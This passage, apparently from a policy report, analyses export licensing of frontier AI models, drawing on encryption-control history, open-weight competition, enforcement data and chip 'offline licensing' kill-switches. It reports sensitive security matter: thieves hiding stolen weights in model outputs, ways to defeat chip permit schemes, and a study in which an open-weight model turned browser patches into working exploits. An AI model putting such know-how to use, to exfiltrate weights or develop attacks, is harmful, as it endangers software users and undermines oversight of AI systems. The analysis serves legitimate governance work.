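A thief who controls the server could also hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that a separate, trusted server repeat the model's calculations and flag any answer that the approved model would have been very unlikely to produce. For a service that sends out about a terabyte a day, they estimate that this would extend the time needed to steal a one-terabyte model from about one day to more than 200. They tested the method on models with up to 30 billion parameters, which are much smaller than the models that states would most want to steal.

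A slow theft may also be worthless. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the model could be obsolete by the time the thief has all of it. A discharge-letter model that took 200 days to steal would probably be no better than one the thief could have downloaded for free.

None of these limits would stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building. The site therefore has to control which devices people bring in, and the US company can watermark the weights to help trace a leak. Brown and colleagues found such watermarks cheap and reasonably hard to remove. If each site received a differently marked copy, the company could tell which site a leaked copy came from. The license would then need a separate hash for each site, since a watermark changes the file. A watermark might help officials find the person responsible, but it wouldn't let them recover the copy.

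### Encryption software in the 1990s

The US government has tried before to license software that anyone could copy. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could easily export mass-market products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, but stronger products generally needed individual approval. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without bringing charges.

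The government then tried to use export licenses to change the products. For two years from January 1997, companies could export encryption with 56-bit keys if they committed to developing key recovery, which would let authorities obtain the key to a user's data. Companies had to submit plans, and officials reviewed their progress every six months. These conditions made American products less attractive. A bank in Frankfurt had little reason to buy a system designed to let officials recover its keys when a European company sold one without this feature.

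The permitted products were also becoming weak. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit encryption key in under three days.

The rules treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that contained printed source code, but not of a disk with the same code. PGP's supporters therefore printed the program's source code as books and shipped them legally to Europe, where volunteers scanned the pages and rebuilt the program in 1997. Nobody could do this with a large AI model, because one terabyte of weights would fill about 670 million pages, at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page.

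Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995 because they required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals panel agreed by two to one in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing, so it never became binding precedent. Another appeals court did hold in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

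A developer who wanted to publish controlled weights today could make a similar argument. It might be harder to win, because the judges in Bernstein's case relied on the fact that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and nobody reads a file of weights for its ideas.

In January 2000 the Commerce Department allowed companies to export mass-market encryption of any strength to most foreign customers after a single technical review. Exporters of publicly available source code only had to notify the government. Restrictions on a few embargoed countries remained. The licensing system had probably slowed the spread of strong encryption in commercial products, but it couldn't keep the technology from anyone determined to get it.

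### The cost of running a copy

Encryption is an imperfect comparison because PGP ran on an ordinary home computer. A one-terabyte model needs at least eight H200s just to hold its weights, since each chip has 141 gigabytes of memory. Eight H200s cost more than $900,000 at October's prices on the Chinese mainland. A thief without suitable chips would find the weights very hard to use, so governments can still limit the damage by licensing the chips.

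This control is better at limiting how widely a thief can use the model than at preventing its use. A Chinese company can rent up to 757 H200s abroad without triggering the US data center rule, enough to run 94 copies of a one-terabyte model. A small-scale attacker needs much less. AISI estimates that running GLM-5.2 through a long simulated cyberattack, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $46. Hardware requirements also fall over time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in August 2025, models that fit on consumer chips matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

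When controls fail, strong encryption mostly protects its users, though it can hinder the police, whereas a model that writes attack code can harm people who have never used it. Governments therefore have a better reason to accept the burdens of licensing for such a model than they had for encryption, even if the license only delays its spread.

### Chinese open-weight models as substitutes

The experience with key recovery supports the most common commercial objection to AI licensing, that buyers will go elsewhere. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, argued after Kimi K3's release that the United States can't risk slowing AI development with excessive regulation, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The alternatives are already popular. The National Law Review reports that by mid-2026 users had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than a billion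 times, and about 40 percent of new derivative models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, were based on them.

DeepSeek V4-Pro is attractive partly because of its low price. In AISI's tests, a simulated attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at advertised prices, compared with about $85 with a leading Anthropic model, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

Buyers who choose open-weight models also give up little in overall ability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. A buyer who wants open weights and the highest scores therefore has a reason to choose a Chinese model.

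The objection is strong in the hospital case, because a full 90-day license review could use up almost the whole lead. By the time approval arrived, the hospital group could download a model about as capable as the one it had applied for. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. At 4 bits per parameter, it would need only about ten of the hospital group's 100 H200s. The group would have to test whether Kimi K3.1 Pro reads scans or writes discharge letters as well as the US model.

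The gap is wider in cybersecurity. On October 16, 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model on its index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. In July, AISI had found GLM-5.2 about four months behind on short hacking tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. CAISI also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so their results don't show that the gap grew between July and October. AISI's figures suggest the gap had narrowed by July, since open-weight models had been six to ten months behind for most of 2025.

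Supporters of licensing can reply that six months are valuable when the ability is dangerous. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers have similar tools. Epoch AI showed in October 2026 what attackers can do once the gap closes. Its researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet sent to users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. A license that limits such an ability to vetted customers for another six months will achieve little unless browser makers use the time to deliver fixes faster.

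The length of the delay is also uncertain. AISI warns that its July results don't predict how quickly open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the real lead is longer than the public one. Distillation or stolen weights could shorten the delay.

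These estimates support strict licenses only for models with a dangerous ability that no open-weight model has. The January 2025 exemption for weaker closed models had a similar aim, but it used the amount of training as the measure of a model's power. Testing for the dangerous ability directly would be better. Officials could repeat the tests whenever a strong open-weight model appeared, and relax the license once anyone could download a model with the same ability.

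A quick review with a few conditions would make more sense for the hospital assistant than a long one. Philippine officials should also require the doctor's signature through a general rule for hospitals instead of through the US company's license. The hospital group would then have to follow the rule even if it switched to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

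## Enforcing, suspending and revoking a license

Suppose the account list for the hospital deployment shows 2,300 users, but the license allows only 2,000. The extra 300 might be newly hired nurses, or an insurer might be using the hospital group's access. Until officials know which, they can block new accounts and ask for an explanation within ten days. Revoking the license immediately could harm patients when the hospital had only hired more staff.

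US officials can take several measures short of revoking a license. In fiscal year 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent 455 warning letters and carried out 705 detentions and 232 seizures, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It also issued 29 denial orders, which bar a person or company from dealing in items subject to US export rules. Such an order could hurt the Malaysian firm more than a fine, because US suppliers would have to stop selling it chips and software.

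The hospital license could match responses to breaches as follows. The deadlines are illustrative.

| Breach | First response | If the problem continues |
|---|---|---|
| A monthly report arrives late | Reminder, with 10 days to send it | No new accounts |
| The servers run an unapproved version | 24 hours to restore the approved files | Suspension |
| The US company hides a successful jailbreak | Fine and a special audit | Revocation, no new licenses for the company |
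| Someone uses the decryption key on an unlisted server | Immediate suspension | Revocation, criminal investigation, no further supply |

A company should face much harsher consequences for hiding a jailbreak than for reporting one. If a company lost its license after reporting a jailbreak on time, other companies would have a good reason not to look for jailbreaks.

A license holder can also lose an approval without breaking a condition. In September 2025 BIS revoked the standing approvals that had let some foreign-owned chip factories in China import US equipment without individual licenses. BIS described the approvals as a loophole and gave the factories 120 days to obtain licenses.

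### What officials can switch off

A provider can quickly suspend access only to systems it still controls. The June 2026 order gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to cut off foreign users of two hosted models, and closing a single account takes seconds. A sealed copy takes longer to stop, because a model already loaded into the chips' memory may keep running without the key until someone restarts the servers.

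Withholding updates is slower and can backfire, because the hospital group's copy would keep working with any known flaws in its filters unfixed. Officials should therefore allow security fixes even when they block improvements.

Delivered chips keep working after BIS revokes their license. BIS can refuse to license new ones, but chips fail so rarely that the Malaysian firm, which has 1,000, would lose only four or five a year. Losing future supply matters mainly to a firm that wants to expand or buy the next generation. Officials can pursue people who hold copied weights, but they can't switch off the copies.

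### Chips that need a renewed permit

Chipmakers could make delivered chips easier to control by requiring a digital permit that expires, a technique called offline licensing. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes one version, which works in four steps:

1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to whoever issues the permits.
2. If the issuer approves further use, it signs the number with a secret key.
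3. The chip checks the signature and adds a fixed amount of work to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the chip stops when none is left.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old permit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that the chip doesn't need an internet connection, since somebody can bring the permit on a physical drive. Chips could slow down instead of stopping when a permit runs out.

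An ordinary "off" signal would be unreliable because the owner could disconnect the chip or shield it from the signal. With offline licensing, officials revoke permission by refusing to renew it, so the chips keep running until the current permit is used up. If each permit covered 30 days of normal use, the chips would run for an average of 15 days after a decision to revoke. Shorter permits would reduce the delay but make the hospitals more dependent on the issuer. In Petrie's design, the allowance also returns to zero when a chip loses power, so after a blackout in Malaysia the hospital system could not restart until the issuer replied.

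Intel already sells licenses that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. But *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls research on hardware licensing for AI "nascent". New firmware might add a permit requirement to existing AI chips, although a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it.

Petrie's design should be harder to defeat because it spreads thousands of small security circuits across each chip, and an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the rest. Ten thousand such circuits would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100-sized chip. But they would have to be built into new chips, so they would not help with the Malaysian firm's H200s. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that flaws in the security features could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

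#### Who holds the signing key

A thief who stole the signing key could issue unlimited permits. If an attacker destroyed every copy of the key, the chips would eventually stop working for good. Petrie recommends separate keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from theft. He also recommends backups in several places to protect against destruction, although these give a thief more places to steal the key from.

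Coercion is harder to prevent by technical means. If a US chipmaker held the key, the US government could order it to refuse renewals and so shut down machines that a Malaysian company had bought. One remedy is to require signatures from several parties. If a permit needed signatures from any two of the US, Malaysian and Philippine governments, the US could not stop the chips on its own, and a thief would need two keys. But Malaysia and the Philippines could then keep the chips running over US objections, so the US would probably demand a veto, which would bring back the original problem.

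Petrie and colleagues suggest limiting the key holder's power by letting chips perform a list of tasks even after a permit expires. The list could include running one approved model with its safeguards on, so the hospital assistant would keep drafting letters but the chips would not train a new model. But officials could not reliably change this list later, so the chips would still run the approved model even if someone discovered a serious flaw in it.

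*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes a milder option in which the importing side issues the permits and inspectors from the other side monitor the process. US officials would then see which chips Malaysia had renewed permits for, but could not block the renewals. The US is not close to requiring any of this, even under the Chip Security Act.

### Fines and waiting times at BIS

BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of an illegal transaction or about $374,000 per violation, whichever is higher. In Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*, a US official argues that these limits are too low to deter violations. If a reseller makes a $400,000 profit on an illegal $1 million sale, the maximum fine is $2 million, so the sale loses money on average only if the chance of paying that fine exceeds 20 percent. The possibility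 of prison also deters, but mostly people whom US authorities can arrest.

Total penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and much of the increase came from a few very large cases. Cadence Design Systems, which exported chip-design tools to blacklisted Chinese parties, paid $95 million, or 88 percent of all administrative penalties in 2025. In February 2026 the equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay $252 million, more than twice the 2025 administrative total. The yearly figures are therefore a poor guide to how likely a smaller company is to be fined for breaking a license condition.

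Commerce Secretary Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Past results partly support this. In fiscal year 2025, BIS's enforcement unit cost $87 million and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution. Even without the Cadence penalty, the unit brought in roughly twice its cost. But additional agents may not find cases as large, and an agency that has to justify its budget with fines has less reason to spend time preventing violations.

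The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July 2026 that enforcement resources were "spread too thin." Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* reports that the administration asked for $450 million for the whole bureau, compared with $235 million in 2026. The request for enforcement breaks down as follows, according to Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*:

| Enforcement unit | 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
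|---|---|---|
| Budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions | 299 | 669 |
| Officials posted abroad | 25 | 65 |

These are requests, and Congress decides how much BIS gets. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full $450 million would leave BIS with too few resources for its work. BIS also has to spend any new money where it is needed. In 2025 the congressional audit office, GAO, found that BIS had not assessed its long-term staffing needs, although its funding had roughly doubled since 2013.

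In fiscal year 2025 BIS completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers and shipments in 73 countries, only 54 of them before shipment. The Commerce Department's inspector general later found that BIS was not consistently verifying where controlled exports to China ended up (Salehi, 2026, *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight*).

Licensing has also slowed. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025 in an average of 62 days, up from 38 days in fiscal year 2023. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, an early 2026 survey by CSIS, a Washington research center, 56 percent of responding exporters put their average wait above 180 days, twice the legal limit. Only 31 firms gave substantive answers, about two-thirds of them in the semiconductor industry, and firms with bad experiences may have been more likely to respond.

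Both accounts can be accurate. If nine applications in ten took 40 days and the tenth took 260, the average would be 62. BIS's average also covers only the applications it has processed, so a case pending for a year doesn't count yet. Firms that mainly exported to China reported a median wait of 210 days, compared with 135 for other firms, so China policy explains only part of the delay.

One current and two former BIS employees told NPR that Kessler personally screens every application for fear of a wrong decision, according to WXXI News' *The White House's preferred economic tools are hitting snags* (2026). If they are right, hiring more licensing officers would not by itself clear the backlog. Slow decisions also make suspensions harsher, because a provider that has fixed its filter must still wait for someone at BIS to read the evidence before it can resume service.

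### Accredited private auditors

Private auditors of the kind Grunewald proposes could do much of the inspection work. BIS could make hiring one a condition of a license, or exempt some exports from licensing if the importer hired one. The proposed inspection rate is 840 visits a year for every million AI chips, nearly half the number of checks BIS made worldwide in 2025. BIS would need an estimated 6 to 14 staff to run the program, though Grunewald stresses that this figure is very uncertain.

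Because importers would choose and pay their auditors, the Malaysian firm would have good reason to prefer one that rarely finds anything. Penalties for ignoring an approved plan would not prevent this, since a lenient auditor could complete every step and still accept a poor explanation for missing chips. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) similarly points out that an end-use certificate is only the buyer's own account, and a buyer who intends to divert goods won't admit it.

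The proposal would also let manufacturers act as auditors. This seems unwise, because a server maker would be looking for violations by customers it hoped to sell to again.

BIS could reduce the conflict by collecting the auditors' fees itself. Even a few repeat inspections would deter fraud. If BIS repeated 5 percent of visits and an auditor falsified 20 reports in a year, BIS would have about a 64 percent chance of rechecking at least one of them. For a million chips, that would mean 42 repeat visits a year, which BIS could manage even with its current staff.

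### Foreign reactions to the American "switch"

An importing country has the opposite worry, that the exporter will enforce too readily. At the G7 summit in June 2026, five days after the order to Anthropic, President Macron called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but warned that cutting off foreign access could lower the value of American AI companies. He also promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

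India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, raised similar concerns. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that several delegations discussed with Lutnick a "trusted partner" status for countries as well as companies, but that the summit ended without an agreement. According to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026), France's research minister, Philippe Baptiste, warned that the cutoff threatened work in mathematics and the sciences.

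Governments have since looked for ways to depend less on the United States. Austria urged the EU to explore hosting Anthropic (Abdullahi, 2026, *Austria Urges EU to Explore Hosting Anthropic After US AI Access Restrictions*). European servers alone would not have helped in June, because the order covered foreign users wherever the servers were. In an action plan on cybersecurity and AI published on July 7, the European Commission acknowledged that the most advanced AI comes mainly from outside the EU and that opaque processes often determine who can use it (Sevenard and Cook, 2026, *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*).

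Building alternatives is expensive, but estimates of the cost vary widely. According to ITPro's *Europe must invest in its own AI companies*, the EU puts the cost of its proposed sovereignty law at up to €18 billion, while research for CCIA Europe, a trade body with mostly American members, predicts €115 billion over ten years. Arthur Mensch, co-founder of the French developer Mistral, argues that the expense is worthwhile. Both he and CCIA Europe's members have a commercial interest in the debate.

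Companies can diversify more cheaply. Executives from Siemens, Renault and Orange said in June that they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models, according to a brief report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *美国对人工智能的限制促使欧洲企业分散风险* (2026). They had evidently started before the cutoff, and the cutoff gave them another reason to continue.

In *Keeping Europe's Technological Choices Open*, Ballesteros argues that full technological independence is neither possible nor desirable and that Europe should aim to keep its choices open. This is a more realistic goal for the Philippines too. The hospital group could keep a downloaded model ready as a substitute, and officials could test and approve it in advance. Washington could not withdraw this second model, but the group would have to pay for two sets of tests.

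### Protecting license holders from arbitrary revocation

US law gives a license holder little protection. Under the EAR, BIS can suspend or revoke a license without notice, and appeals go to the under secretary who runs the bureau. If Kessler, the current under secretary, does screen every application, a company that appealed could be asking him to reverse his own decision. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts BIS's decisions from the usual federal rules on court review, though a company can still argue that an order exceeds the government's authority.

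Courts may be too slow. The National Law Review reports that a February 2026 presidential directive ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. A court blocked parts of that action 27 days later. In April 2025, a private BIS letter stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and the company took a $5.5 billion charge. The government reversed its position that July without publishing a document.

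Published criteria would not delay an urgent suspension, because officials would write them beforehand. BIS could state, for example, that it will suspend a hosted model if a jailbreak gives users a serious hacking ability that they couldn't get elsewhere. Officials could keep an emergency power for dangers nobody had foreseen, but they would have to explain each use within days. The need to protect secret intelligence is not a good reason to withhold the criteria, since officials can publish a rule without publishing the evidence in a particular case.

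Advance notice of a suspension or revocation makes sense when officials are changing a policy or a customer has only filed a report late, but it is dangerous when they suspect the customer of something serious. A thief with a fast connection can copy the weights in hours, so even a day's warning would be too much for a customer suspected of planning theft. A suspect with hosted access can't take the weights but could still use the warning to finish an attack.

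An appeal can follow a suspension. Officials could cut off access immediately, give written reasons within three days and present their evidence to an independent reviewer with security clearance. The suspension would lapse after 14 days unless the reviewer upheld it. BIS's backlog creates a real risk that a missed deadline would restore access to a dangerous model, so the rules could allow one short extension if a senior official signed a public request for it.

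The hospitals would benefit most from time to move to another system. If they produce 11,000 discharge letters a day and each takes a doctor ten minutes longer without the assistant, a sudden cutoff would add more than 1,800 hours to doctors' work every day. But a general right to 30 days for such a move would have made the June order pointless, since the government withdrew it after 18 days.

How long a service can safely keep running after a suspension is ordered depends on the reason for the suspension. If a jailbreak lets users write attack code, officials could close open-ended access at once and leave the hospital service running, because its form accepts only scans and patient notes. If the model misreads scans, radiologists should take over that work the same day, though doctors could still use the model for letters. If someone is stealing the weights from the Malaysian servers, those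 servers have to stop immediately, and the US company could serve the hospitals from Virginia while they prepare a substitute. The license should set out these arrangements in advance, including permission to send patient records to Virginia in an emergency.
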